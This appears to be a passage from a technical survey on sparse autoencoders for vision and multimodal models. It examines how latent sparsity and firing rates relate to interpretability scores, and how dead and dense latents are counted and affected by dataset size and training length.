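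Relating sparsity to meaning requires independent scores, such as the monosemanticity score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. In Prisma, for example, Joseph and colleagues still saw polysemantic latents in TopK SAEs with *k* set to 64 and 128, and they suggest that images may need a higher *k*. This would fit Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding on synthetic data that too low an L0 makes latents mix concepts. But Joseph and colleagues don't report how polysemantic the latents are at higher values of *k*, so short training or the SAE's design could equally explain the mixing.

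## Whether sparser latents are more meaningful

An SAE with a lower L0 might have more meaningful latents on average than one with a higher L0, which researchers test by comparing SAEs trained with different settings. Within a single SAE, the latents that fire rarely might also be more meaningful than those that fire often, which researchers test by comparing those latents with each other.

Both tests rely on measures of meaning, which *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) calls functional. Unlike structural measures such as L0, these measures have to be adapted to what images show.

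### The MonoSemanticity score

The main functional measure for image SAEs is the MonoSemanticity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. If a latent stands for one concept, the images that activate it should resemble each other. Pach and colleagues turn this idea into a number for each latent:

1. Take a large set of images that the SAE did not see in training, such as the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet.
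2. Pass each image through a separate image model, usually DINOv2, and compute the cosine similarity *s*ₙₘ between the resulting vectors for every pair of images.
3. Record the latent's activation on each image and rescale the activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the rescaled values *ã*ₙ.
4. Give each pair of images a weight equal to the product of its two rescaled activations.
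5. Average the similarities using these weights, leaving out pairs of an image with itself.

$$
\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m}
$$

Suppose a latent has activations of 5 and 4 on two koala photographs, 1 on a truck and 0 on a beach. The rescaled values are 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. If the koalas have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the truck, the three pairs with nonzero weights have weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.16, and the score is 0.65. The beach has no effect because the latent's activation on it is 0.

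The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs, *N*(*N* − 1), instead of the sum of the weights. It would give 0.13 for this example, and a latent active on 1% of the images could never score above about 0.0001. The reported scores go up to 1.00, so Pach and colleagues must have divided by the sum of the weights. With the printed formula, rare latents would score low just because they are rare, so the scores couldn't show whether sparser latents are more meaningful.

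### Agreement with human judgment

To check the score, Pach and colleagues showed pairs of image grids to 71 people on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each grid held the 16 ImageNet training images that most strongly activated one latent or one of the image model's own neurons. Participants chose the grid whose images looked more similar and more focused on the same thing. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs, and the researchers used the majority answer.

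The majority agreed with the score in 79% of cases. Agreement was 56%, barely above chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 66% when they differed by 0.1 to 0.2. It was above 90% when they differed by more than 0.5.

This is good evidence that the score measures how alike a latent's strongest images look, but weaker evidence about monosemanticity. People saw only the top 16 images, so they couldn't notice if a latent that responds strongly to koalas also responds more weakly to trucks. They also judged similarity, which is what the score computes.

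### Changing K

Pach and colleagues then trained Matryoshka SAEs with four values of K on the final output of a Large-size CLIP model, using one vector per image. The mean firing rates below are L0 divided by the number of latents, 768.

| K | Measured L0 | Variance explained | Mean score | Highest score | Mean firing rate over images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 31% | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.12% |
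| 10 | 9.9 | 61% | 0.19 | 0.79 | 1.3% |
| 20 | 20.0 | 67% | 0.16 | 0.82 | 2.6% |
| 50 | 50.1 | 75% | 0.07 | 0.69 | 6.5% |

The paper's caption implies 12,288 latents, which is probably wrong. The row for K = 20 matches the paper's separate results for the SAE with 768 latents on L0, variance explained and all the scores, but not those for 12,288 latents.

These four SAEs are the strongest evidence from image models that population sparsity matters. The mean score rises fivefold as L0 falls from 50 to 1, and CLIP's own neurons average only 0.01. Reconstruction worsens as L0 falls, so Pach and colleagues settled on K = 20 as a compromise.

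The scores of individual latents vary a lot around these means, with a standard deviation of 0.17 at K = 20. The mean scores at K = 10 and K = 50 differ by 0.12, and when two latents' scores differed by that much, people agreed with the ranking by score only about two times in three.

Part of the trend also follows from how many images each latent covers. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images in each of 1,000 classes. The average latent is active on about 59 images at K = 1, roughly one class, and on about 3,300 at K = 50, as many images as 65 classes contain. A latent that broad can hardly score well, even if it represents a single concept such as "outdoors".

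### Changing the number of latents

The same study includes SAEs of different widths, all with K = 20. These make a useful comparison because L0 stays nearly constant while the average latent becomes much rarer. The figures are again for Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's final output:

| Latents | Measured L0 | Variance explained | Mean score | Highest score | Mean firing rate over images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
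| 768 | 20.0 | 67% | 0.16 | 0.82 | 2.6% |
| 3,072 | 19.8 | 74% | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.64% |
| 12,288 | 20.2 | 78% | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.16% |
| 49,152 | 22.5 | 78% | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.05% |

The mean firing rate falls by a factor of 57 from the narrowest SAE to the widest, but the mean monosemanticity score rises at first and then drops below its value for the narrowest SAE. So making latents fire less often doesn't reliably make them more monosemantic by this score.

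Pach and colleagues name SAE width and sparsity as the two main influences on monosemanticity. Wider SAEs do have higher-scoring best latents and more latents above any given score, but they also have more latents in total, and so more chances of containing a very good one. The perfect score of 1.00 may not mean much either. The average latent in the widest SAE is active on only about 23 of the 50,000 images. If a latent is active on just two images, its score is the similarity of those two, which could be close to 1 if they are near-duplicates.

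Comparing the two tables suggests that L0 affects the mean score even when firing rates are similar. The SAE with K = 1 and 768 latents has a mean firing rate of 0.12% and a mean score of 0.37, while the SAE with K = 20 and 12,288 latents has a mean firing rate of 0.16% and a mean score of 0.19. With only one active latent per image, the SAE probably has to use it to represent the main subject. With 20, it can also represent the background, colours and texture, and images that share a texture may otherwise look quite different.

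The layer also matters. BatchTopK SAEs with 4,096 latents had nearly the same L0 at layer 11 (19.4) and layer 22 (19.7), but their mean score was five times as high at layer 22 (0.20 compared with 0.04), a difference that could not be predicted from L0 alone.

### What a score based on image similarity favours

The score is higher for narrow concepts than for broad ones. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on iNaturalist, a dataset of photographs of living things, and sized its nested groups to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in it. The latents in the smallest group had a mean score of 0.06, and those added last had a mean of 0.24. The later latents also tended to respond to more closely related species. A perfect "bird" latent would be just as monosemantic as a perfect "heron" latent, but it would score lower because birds vary more than herons.

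The score can also be higher for latents that mix concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed such mixing when L0 was too low. A latent that mixed koalas with eucalyptus leaves would respond most to photographs showing both, and those look more alike than koala photographs in general, so it would score higher than a correct koala latent. In the four SAEs with different K, the mean score rises as K falls to 1, where the SAE explains less than a third of the variance, so the score can't show which K is right.

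The comparison with CLIP's own neurons is less informative than it looks because neurons take both positive and negative values. Rescaling them to the range from 0 to 1 puts a typical image somewhere in the middle, whereas a latent is exactly zero on most images. If a neuron responded at full strength to 50 nearly identical koala photographs and sat at 0.5 on the other 49,950 images, the koala pairs would carry about 0.0004% of the total weight, and the score would be practically the average similarity of two random images. All of CLIP's neurons score close to 0.0135, with a standard deviation of 0.0003 or less at the final output. This uniformity suggests that the score hardly depends on what the images that most strongly activate a dense unit have in common.

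The score also depends on the image model used to measure similarity. With DINOv2, the neurons average 0.01 and the latents of the 3,072-wide SAE average 0.23. With a smaller CLIP model, the averages are 0.48 and 0.62, so a score can't be interpreted without knowing which model was used. Scores from the two models agreed with the human judgments about equally well.

Chiaburu and colleagues point out that Pach and colleagues score with a different image model from the one their SAEs explain. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), a paper on extra sparsity penalties for TopK SAEs, instead measures similarity in the same space that the SAE decomposes. This risks circularity because images that activate a latent share a component along its encoder direction, so they are likely to be somewhat similar in that space even if a person would see nothing in common. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders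 via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs neither an embedding model nor concept labels, which would avoid having to choose between the two spaces.

### Frequent and rare latents in the same image SAE

Within a single SAE, however, the evidence suggests that sparser latents are less meaningful. *From What to How* (2025), a study of the components that SAEs find in CLIP, compares each latent's firing rate on ImageNet with its "clarity", a score based on the 20 training images that activate it most. Latents that fired more often tended to be clearer, which the paper notes contradicts the common assumption that sparsity promotes interpretability. This finding fits the impression of Lim and colleagues that many rare, weak latents had no recognisable meaning.

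Latents that fire often may be clearer partly because they also activate more strongly. In the same comparison, clarity correlated most with a latent's mean activation on its top five images. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that firing rate and mean activation are strongly correlated in TopK SAEs on three vision transformers, including CLIP and DINOv2. Comparing latents of equal activation strength would show whether firing rate has an effect of its own.

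Using a fixed number of top images also gives frequent latents an advantage. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images. A latent that fires on 1% of them is active on 13,000, so its top 20 are the strongest 0.15% of its activations. A latent that fires on 0.002% is active on only 26, so its top 20 include most of its weak and accidental activations. The MonoSemanticity score tends to do the opposite, because it counts every active image and so includes the full range of images that activate a frequent latent. The same latent could therefore do well on one score and badly on the other.

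### Radiology reports

In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) tested nearly every latent of one SAE, including the unimpressive ones that most studies leave out. They studied MAIRA-2, which writes the findings section of a chest X-ray report. An image encoder turns each X-ray into 1,369 vectors, and a 32-layer language model processes these together with text such as the reason for the examination.

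Their SAE decomposes the residual stream at layer 15, in the middle of the language model, not the image encoder. Each sample is one token, and the researchers kept only the last of each X-ray's 1,369 tokens. At most three of the roughly 220 tokens per case are therefore image tokens, so the firing rates describe text almost entirely.

GPT-4o read text excerpts on which a latent was either inactive or strongly active and wrote a short description of the latent. It then used the description to predict whether the latent would be active on other excerpts, usually 200. The F1 score of these predictions measured the latent's interpretability. Only 288 of the 16,384 latents scored above 0.75, while about 7,500 scored below 0.5, the level of random guessing.

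Bouzid and colleagues observed no correlation between firing rate and F1, though they give no coefficient. Individual latents show how wide the range is:

| Description of the latent | F1 | Active tokens out of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation of the hemidiaphragm (one half of the diaphragm) | 0.97 | 159 |
| Positions of tubes relative to anatomical landmarks | 0.86 | 329 |
| Positions of medical devices or lines | 0.86 | 24,497 |
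| Comparison with earlier images | 0.67 | About 434,000 |

The densest latent fired on 99.3% of tokens and had an F1 of 0.40. Among the clear latents, one fired about 150 times as often as another, so a cut-off on firing rate would have removed some of the best. The figure of 0.97 is less certain than the others because the active test examples came from the top fifth of a latent's activations, which here is at most about 32 of 159 tokens.

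Finding no correlation is fairly weak evidence that none exists. GPT-4o had no access to the X-rays, so it may have failed to describe latents that respond to image content, and such errors would hide a moderate relationship. But giving it the written findings in place of the image did not produce more interpretable latents.

In a second test, Bouzid and colleagues steered the model by adding a latent's decoder column to the residual stream at every token, and a language model judged whether the report changed in the intended way. Among 50 latents with an F1 above 0.85, those that fired more often steered better (Spearman's ρ = 0.40). The researchers suspect this is because the model has learned frequent concepts more thoroughly.

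### Rare latents without training

A latent can fire rarely without having learned anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes a small test on CLIP B/32 using four of the Prisma SAEs, from layers 3, 5, 7 and 9. The researchers paired each SAE with one of the same design with random weights. They picked latents with a firing rate below 0.1% from both and showed images at four activation levels for each latent, from the strongest down to the 25th percentile. Including weaker activations is a good idea because a polysemantic latent may look consistent only in its top images.

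Some trained latents at layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many at layers 5 and 7 remained ambiguous, and the paper concludes that the difference is "not always sharp". The comparison relies on looking at example images, without a score, so it doesn't measure how large the difference is. It does show that a firing rate below 0.1% is no evidence that training has found a concept. A rare latent can also respond to two unrelated concepts.

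The same paper tests language models more extensively, holding L0 at 160 and varying how much the SAE can learn. With ordinary training on Gemma-2-2B, text descriptions predicted the activity of BatchTopK latents with 90% accuracy (chance is 50%). When the decoder columns had to stay close to their random starting directions, accuracy was still 88%. When the encoder directions were frozen at random values, about 30% of latents reached at least 70% accuracy.

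The 88% figure is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems. "Close" means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so a column can rotate by up to 37 degrees and still count. That is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any concept direction, and the encoder was also free to learn. Freezing the encoder is a stricter test, and most latents did worse under it. Even so, SAEs with the same L0 can differ greatly in how much they have learned.

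The paper's results on synthetic data are another reason to be wary of the rarest latents. In one setting, the frequencies of the true concepts ranged from about 0.0003% to 6% of samples. A TopK SAE recovered 43% of the concepts, while the other three types of SAE recovered 7% to 9%, and nearly all the recovered concepts were among the most frequent. Rare concepts give an SAE few examples to learn from and contribute little to the reconstruction error.

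### Dense latents with a function

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that dense latents in language models come from the model's activations and are not an accident of training, although researchers often treat them as training failures. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and counted a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the directions represented by one SAE's dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, which learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other latents, dense latents appeared as before.

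Many dense latents form pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent can't be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is rarely near zero, one of the two is active almost all the time, so their firing rates add up to nearly 100%. The two latents therefore can't both fire rarely, however clear their meaning.

Sun and colleagues identified what several groups of dense latents do. Some track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. Others raise or lower the probability of words with a certain initial letter. One of these fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Another group relates to the uncertainty of the model's next-word predictions, and removing one such latent's direction changed that uncertainty.

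A latent can have a function without being monosemantic. Some dense latents in the middle layers seem to mark the current topic, whatever it is. One pair distinguishes casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers steered the model with these pairs, a language model judging the output could usually relate it to the pair's meaning in the same text. When it compared the output with examples from other texts, 53% to 80% of its judgments were "unclear".

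Dense latents of this kind would do badly on any test of whether their strongest examples share a subject. That may be why the densest radiology latents had such poor descriptions. Image models could have similar latents, such as ones for a patch's position or brightness, but Sun and colleagues studied only text.

### Whether the findings conflict

Pach and colleagues found higher scores at a lower L0, whereas *From What to How* found clearer latents at higher firing rates. The two findings are compatible because one compares SAEs and the other compares latents within an SAE. Here is an invented example with two latents from each of two SAEs:

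| | Firing rate over images | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with low L0, latent 1 | 0.1% | 0.35 |
| SAE with low L0, latent 2 | 0.2% | 0.40 |
| SAE with high L0, latent 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| SAE with high L0, latent 2 | 8% | 0.10 |

The sparser SAE has higher scores, but within each SAE, the latents that fire more often tend to score higher. These results are compatible because lowering K changes what every latent learns, while selecting the rare latents of a trained SAE leaves them unchanged. The effect of K therefore doesn't justify discarding frequent latents, and a positive correlation between frequency and score within one SAE doesn't justify training with a higher K.

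The radiology result conflicts even less with that of Pach and colleagues. It comes from a language model's text tokens at a single setting of *k*, so it provides no evidence about how L0 affects an SAE on an image model.

One disagreement remains about the tests. The MonoSemanticity score is based on all the images that activate a latent and tends to be higher for narrow latents, while scores based on a fixed number of top images tend to be higher for frequent ones. On the same SAE, the two kinds of score might therefore correlate with firing rate in opposite directions. Pach and colleagues planned to release the scores of the latents in their user study, the human choices, and each latent's activations on all 50,000 validation images. A first check could use these data to compute every latent's firing rate and see whether people prefer the rarer or the more frequent latent of a pair from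 the same SAE.

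## Short training and small datasets

A latent's measured firing rate depends on what the latent responds to, how many images the researcher checked, and how long the SAE had trained. With a few hundred images or a few epochs (passes through the training data), the effects of sample size and training time can outweigh the differences between latents that the researcher wants to study.

### How rare a latent can look

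Suppose a researcher encodes *N* images as one vector each, and the images are independent draws from a larger collection. If a latent has a true firing rate of *f*, the probability that it stays silent on all of them is

$$
(1-f)^N \approx e^{-Nf}
$$

In a sample of *N* images, the lowest nonzero firing rate a researcher can measure is 1/*N*. A latent that never fires in the sample may still have a true rate of up to about 3/*N*, because at that rate 5% of such samples would contain no activity. For 500 images, this upper limit is 0.6%. A latent that fires on 0.03% of images would look dead in 86% of samples of this size.

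Latents that fire only a few times are also hard to measure. With 500 images, the 95% confidence intervals are:

| Images on which the latent is active | Measured firing rate | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.005% to 1.1% |
| 5 | 1% | 0.3% to 2.3% |
| 50 | 10% | 7.5% to 13% |

The firing rate of a frequent latent is fairly certain even with 500 images, but the true rates of two latents that each fire only once could differ by a factor of more than 200. Counts of dense latents are therefore much more reliable than counts of dead ones.

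Small datasets can lead to overestimates of the share of dead latents. An SAE with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 32 has a mean firing rate of 0.13%. If every latent fired at exactly this rate, an average of 52% would be silent on a set of 500 images, although none would be dead. With 10,000 images, practically none would be silent. Unequal rates with the same mean would leave more latents silent.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) found that the measured share of dead latents levelled off at about 100,000 evaluation samples for language, image and biological models. The paper's standard SAE has 8,192 latents and keeps 64, which gives a mean firing rate of 0.78%. An SAE with 49,152 latents and the same L0 has a mean rate one sixth as high, so it would probably need about six times as many samples for the share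 to level off.

### Patches and repeated epochs are not new images

Using patches as samples increases *N*, but patches from the same image resemble each other. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a French horn, which covers 50 of the image's 256 patches, and a latent fires on exactly those patches. Its firing rate over patches is 0.02%. If the 128,000 patches in 500 images were independent, the latent would fire about 25 times on average, and it would almost certainly fire at least once. But a sample of 500 images has a 61% chance of containing no French horn, however many patches each image provides.

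Survey statisticians have a formula for this situation. If each of *N* images supplies *m* patches, and ρ is the correlation between a latent's activity on two patches of the same image, the patches are worth about

$$
N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}
$$

independent samples. With 500 images, 256 patches and a correlation of 0.1, the 128,000 patches are worth about 4,800. If the correlation is 1, they are worth 500, the number of images. The correlation differs between latents, so one set of images can measure a texture latent well and an object latent badly.

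Repeating epochs adds training vectors but no new images. Gu and colleagues trained their class-token SAE on two million vectors, counting repeats, and classed a latent as dead after 100,000 vectors without activity. On a dataset of 10,000 images, 100,000 vectors would be ten passes through the same pictures. A latent that stayed inactive throughout would then be evidence only that its true firing rate is below about 0.03%, not below the 0.003% that 100,000 different images would support.

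Repetition also allows an SAE to memorise its training images. With 500 training vectors in a space of more than 500 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate any one vector from the others, so an SAE could give each image its own latent and store the image's vector in that latent's decoder column. It would reconstruct the training set perfectly with an L0 of 1 and a firing rate of 0.2% for every live latent. These are nearly the best possible values for population and lifetime sparsity, but the SAE would have learned no concept that two images share. The problem would be visible on new images, which the SAE would reconstruct poorly.

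### Dead and almost dead latents in DINOv3 and SigLIP 2

Gu and colleagues report unusually complete counts of dead and dense latents for image SAEs. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and *k* = 32 on patches from two large vision transformers: DINOv3, trained without labels, and SigLIP 2, trained with captions. Three of their datasets show only birds (NABirds and CUB) or cars (Cars), and the fourth is ImageNet. They call a latent almost dead if its firing rate is below 10⁻⁷ and dense if the rate is above 10⁻². The validation counts are:

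| Model | Dataset | Dead | Almost dead | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | NABirds | 0 | 0 | 432 |
| DINOv3 | CUB | 1 | 1 | 473 |
| DINOv3 | Cars | 2 | 2 | 363 |
| DINOv3 | ImageNet | 55 | 166 | 407 |
| SigLIP 2 | NABirds | 105 | 105 | 475 |
| SigLIP 2 | CUB | 78 | 78 | 544 |
| SigLIP 2 | Cars | 85 | 85 | 484 |
| SigLIP 2 | ImageNet | 231 | 600 | 431 |

The count of almost dead latents evidently includes the dead ones. The number of patches may explain why the two columns are identical on the three smaller datasets. A firing rate can lie between zero and 10⁻⁷ only if the sample has more than ten million patches, which takes at least 39,063 images at 256 patches per image. In a smaller validation set, a single activation puts a latent above the cut-off, so the two columns have to agree even if some latents almost never fire.

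ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, or 12.8 million patches. A latent that fires on only one of these patches has a rate of 7.8 × 10⁻⁸, just below the cut-off, while a latent that fires on two is above it. If the counts cover the whole validation set, the 111 latents that are almost dead but not dead in the DINOv3 SAE each fired on exactly one patch, as did the 369 such latents in the SigLIP 2 SAE.

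Even ImageNet's validation set is too small for this cut-off. A latent that never activates on its 12.8 million patches could have a true activation rate of up to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, more than twice the cut-off. Showing that a rate is below 10⁻⁷ would take about 30 million independent patches with no activations, or at least 117,000 images.

ImageNet also has more completely dead latents, which sampling doesn't explain. A larger validation set gives every latent more chances to fire, so it should lower the dead count. Gu and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet SAEs are less well optimised because the dataset has more tokens. They trained on 100 million patches, less than a third of the roughly 330 million in ImageNet's training set. Their explanation is plausible, though ImageNet's greater variety may also contribute.

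The dense counts vary much less, between 2.2% and 3.3% of all latents, and don't obviously depend on the size of the validation set. However, the main text gives a different cut-off for dense latents, 0.1% of images. The average latent exceeds this, because it is active on about 0.2% of patches (32/16,384), and a latent's rate over images can't be lower than its rate over patches. A count of dense latents is therefore hard to use without knowing both the cut-off and whether the rate is measured over images or patches.

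### A deepfake detector and 500 faces

In *The Deepfake Detective*, Sahoo and Junkin (2025) trained SAEs briefly on a small dataset. They studied Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model, after adapting its image encoder to tell real faces from generated ones. They used 250 real and 250 fake faces. For each of five layers, they flattened each image's activations into one long vector and trained an SAE on the 500 vectors for at most ten epochs.

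The SAE has 16,384 latents, about 33 for every image in the dataset. Sahoo and Junkin set the number of latents to at most an eighth of the input vector's length. The usual argument for SAEs, that they need more latents than the model has neurons to undo superposition, therefore doesn't apply to this design.

The paper gives several sparsity figures:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Latents active per image, main text | 5–15% |
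| Latents active on at least one image, main text | 10–30% |
| Latents active per image during training | Falls from 44% to under 22% |
| Latents active per image, appendix | 20.8% |

Sahoo and Junkin conclude that each layer needs only a small set of features, and that many are tuned to particular traces of manipulation, such as warped geometry or blurred edges. They say a specialised latent might fire for only a few specific images.

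The figures don't support this reading if they describe the same SAE. An active fraction of 20.8% means about 3,400 active latents per image. At least that many latents must be alive, so the lower figure of 10% ever active, about 1,600 latents, is impossible. At the upper figure of 30%, the average live latent must fire on

$$
\frac{20.8\%}{30\%}\approx 69\%
$$

of the images. If fewer latents are alive, the average is higher. A perfect detector of fake faces would fire on only 50% of this dataset, so the typical live latent is less selective than a latent that merely separates the two classes.

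Sahoo and Junkin don't make this calculation, and the figures may come from different SAEs, because the main text gives ranges over five layers while the appendix describes an "enhanced" pipeline. But the ranges in the main text alone lead to a similar conclusion. If their low ends come from the same layer, and their high ends do too, the average live latent fires on half the images.

The sample size can't explain such high rates, though it can explain some of the silent latents, because a latent with a true rate of 0.3% has a 22% chance of being silent on all 500 images. Sahoo and Junkin take the silent latents as evidence that the layer is less complex than its number of neurons suggests. But 500 similar photographs of faces can't establish that, since the latents may respond to things the photographs don't show.

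Training length is a more likely reason for the high density. In a ReLU encoder with random weights and centred inputs, a latent is active on about half the samples, since its pre-activation is as likely to be positive as negative. The reported starting density of 44% is close to this, and ten epochs of training roughly halved it. The final density may therefore depend as much on when training stopped as on the image model.

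Sahoo and Junkin count a latent as active when it is non-zero "beyond a small tolerance", but they don't give the tolerance. They describe the encoder as a single linear layer and don't mention a ReLU after it. Without a ReLU, hardly any latent would be exactly zero, so the active fraction would depend mainly on the tolerance.

Another of their experiments provides better evidence of specialisation. They added four kinds of artefact to faces at eight strengths and correlated each latent's activation with the artefact's strength. A few hundred of the 16,384 latents had absolute correlations above 0.5. With ten faces at eight strengths, or 80 pictures, chance would produce almost none. But the average absolute correlation over all latents was 0.117, and chance would give about 0.09, so most latents show little sign of tracking the artefacts. Those few hundred latents may be useful even if they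 fire on most images, because their activation varies with the artefact's strength, which a count of active images would miss.

### Ten thousand aircraft

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) also studies a narrow subject but uses far more data. The image model is ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, fine-tuned to recognise 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma split the dataset of 10,000 photographs into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Each photograph gives 49 vectors, one for each position in the final feature map, and the SAE has 8,192 latents.

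| | Deepfake study | Aircraft study |
|---|---|---|
| Images for training the SAE | 500 | 8,000 |
| Vectors per image | 1 | 49 |
| Epochs | At most 10 | 100 |
| Vectors processed, counting repeats | At most 5,000 | 39 million |
| Vectors processed per latent | At most 0.3 | About 4,800 |

Sharma looked for interpretable latents in the test images. Several latents had a clear main theme, including landing gear, fuselage windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. The SAE hadn't seen these images in training, so the kind of memorisation described above can't explain the patterns.

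Even so, none of the eight latents that Sharma selected for closer study was cleanly monosemantic. The landing-gear latent sometimes responded to the engine, and the 50 patches that activated it most strongly all showed Boeing 737s. More data and longer training therefore don't guarantee one concept per latent. Sharma chose these latents partly because they were visually interpretable, so an average latent is probably less clear.

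The 50 strongest patches are also weaker evidence than they seem, because several can come from the same photograph. The test set has 1,000 photographs of 70 families, or about 14 per family. For the biplane latent, 49 of the 50 strongest patches show one family. If that family is of average size, each of its photographs supplies more than three of those patches on average. Judging the latent from one patch per photograph would better show how far the pattern generalises.

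Sharma then tested whether the latents matter to the classifier. Blurring a three-by-three block of positions around the patch where a latent was most active changed the predicted family in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random block in the same image. The rate for individual latents ranged from 4% to 54%. Setting the latent to zero at all 49 positions never changed the prediction and lowered the score for the correct family by only 0.098, whereas the blur lowered it by 4.5. The latents thus point to regions that the classifier uses, but the classifier doesn't depend on any single latent. Sharma attributes this to evidence spread over several latents and positions.

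The control for the second test is weak. Sharma compared suppressing each chosen latent with suppressing a random one, which had almost no effect. But a random latent in a sparse code is usually already inactive on the image, and suppressing an inactive latent changes nothing. Suppressing another latent that is equally active on the same image would be a fairer comparison.

The study doesn't report L0, firing rates or the share of dead latents, so its latents can't be compared with others by sparsity. The SAE explains 99.8% of the variance on the test images, and the CLIP SAEs in an earlier comparison needed many more latents to reach that range. λ is no guide to sparsity either, because Sharma sets it to 0.01 but averages the error over 768 neurons and the penalty over 8,192 latents. This is equivalent to a λ of about 0.0009 in the usual loss, which sums both terms.

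A small dataset is less of a problem when the SAE is narrow and the concepts are common. The Imagenette test by Hindupur and colleagues used 200 latents and ten equally frequent classes, so even a few hundred images would have included dozens of examples of each class.

### Sparsity can rise or fall during learning

Increasing sparsity during training may not mean that a code is improving. Neuroscientists have used models of the visual cortex to test the related assumption that learning a sparse code makes activity sparser. Recordings from young ferrets watching films of natural scenes had shown that activity in the visual cortex becomes less sparse as the animals mature, which seemed to contradict the theory that the cortex learns a sparse code.

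Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, showed that a network's activity can become less sparse while it learns a sparse code. Their network, SAILnet, has 250 model neurons that inhibit each other. Each neuron adjusts its firing threshold to reach a target average rate while the network learns to represent natural images.

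They ran the network twice and changed only the starting conditions:

- With high thresholds and strong inhibition, few model neurons responded at first. The thresholds then came down towards the target rate, and activity became less sparse.
- With low thresholds and weak inhibition, many responded at first, and activity became sparser.

Both networks learned receptive fields (the image patterns that excite a cell) like those in macaque visual cortex and ended with very similar levels of sparseness. In both runs, the fraction of inactive units, population sparseness and lifetime sparseness moved in the same direction.

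Olshausen and Field's older sparse coding model behaves the same way. When its image patterns start with small values, reconstructing an image requires large activations. The model penalizes these, so it pushes many units close to zero. As the patterns grow, more units become active and sparseness falls.

A network that has learned very little can therefore be sparser than a well-trained one. Unlike these models, an L1 SAE with random weights usually starts dense, as in the deepfake study, and a TopK SAE has the same L0 throughout training. But an L1 SAE with strongly negative encoder biases would start sparse and could become denser as it learns. It therefore matters whether the curve has levelled off, regardless of its direction.

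Zylberberg and DeWeese also call lifetime sparseness the more ambiguous measure, because it depends on the time scale of the measurement. For an SAE, it similarly depends on the number and variety of images used to measure it.

### Latents that start out dead

Some latents are silent because of how training began, and a practical amount of further training may not revive them. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with the same settings on different models. Almost no latents were dead in the SAEs trained on GPT-2, but 72% were dead in those trained on AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Rates were also high for several image models.

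The cause is an offset in the activation vectors. Some neurons have a large value that hardly changes between inputs. Let **μ** be the mean activation vector and **w** a latent's encoder direction. Before the ReLU, and with all biases at zero, the latent's value is

$$
\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}=\underbrace{\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}}_{\text{constant}}+\underbrace{\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}_{\text{varies with the input}}
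$$

Suppose one neuron is always near 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on that neuron gets a constant +10 and fires on every input, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires. Only latents with almost no weight on that neuron respond to the input's content.

Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the offset by γ, the length of the mean vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For random initial weights, they derive the share of latents that the ReLU keeps permanently at zero:

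$$
P(\text{dead by ReLU})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)
$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *C* is about 4.26 when one checks 100,000 samples. In a TopK SAE, a latent can also die because others always beat it to a place among the *k* largest. For *k* = 64 and 8,192 latents, their two formulas give:

| γ | Dead by ReLU alone | Dead in a TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
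| 20 | 42% | 99% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

In the last row, the same 64 latents fire on every input and the rest never fire, so which latents are active carries no information about the input. L0 is 64 and the mean firing rate is 0.78%, the same as in a healthy SAE with these settings. Only the spread of the firing rates shows the problem.

The formulas assume normally distributed inputs. When the inputs have heavier tails, some latents that the formulas predict to be dead still activate. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, including some from DINOv2 and DINOv3, γ still predicted the order of the initial death rates well (Spearman's ρ = 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK).

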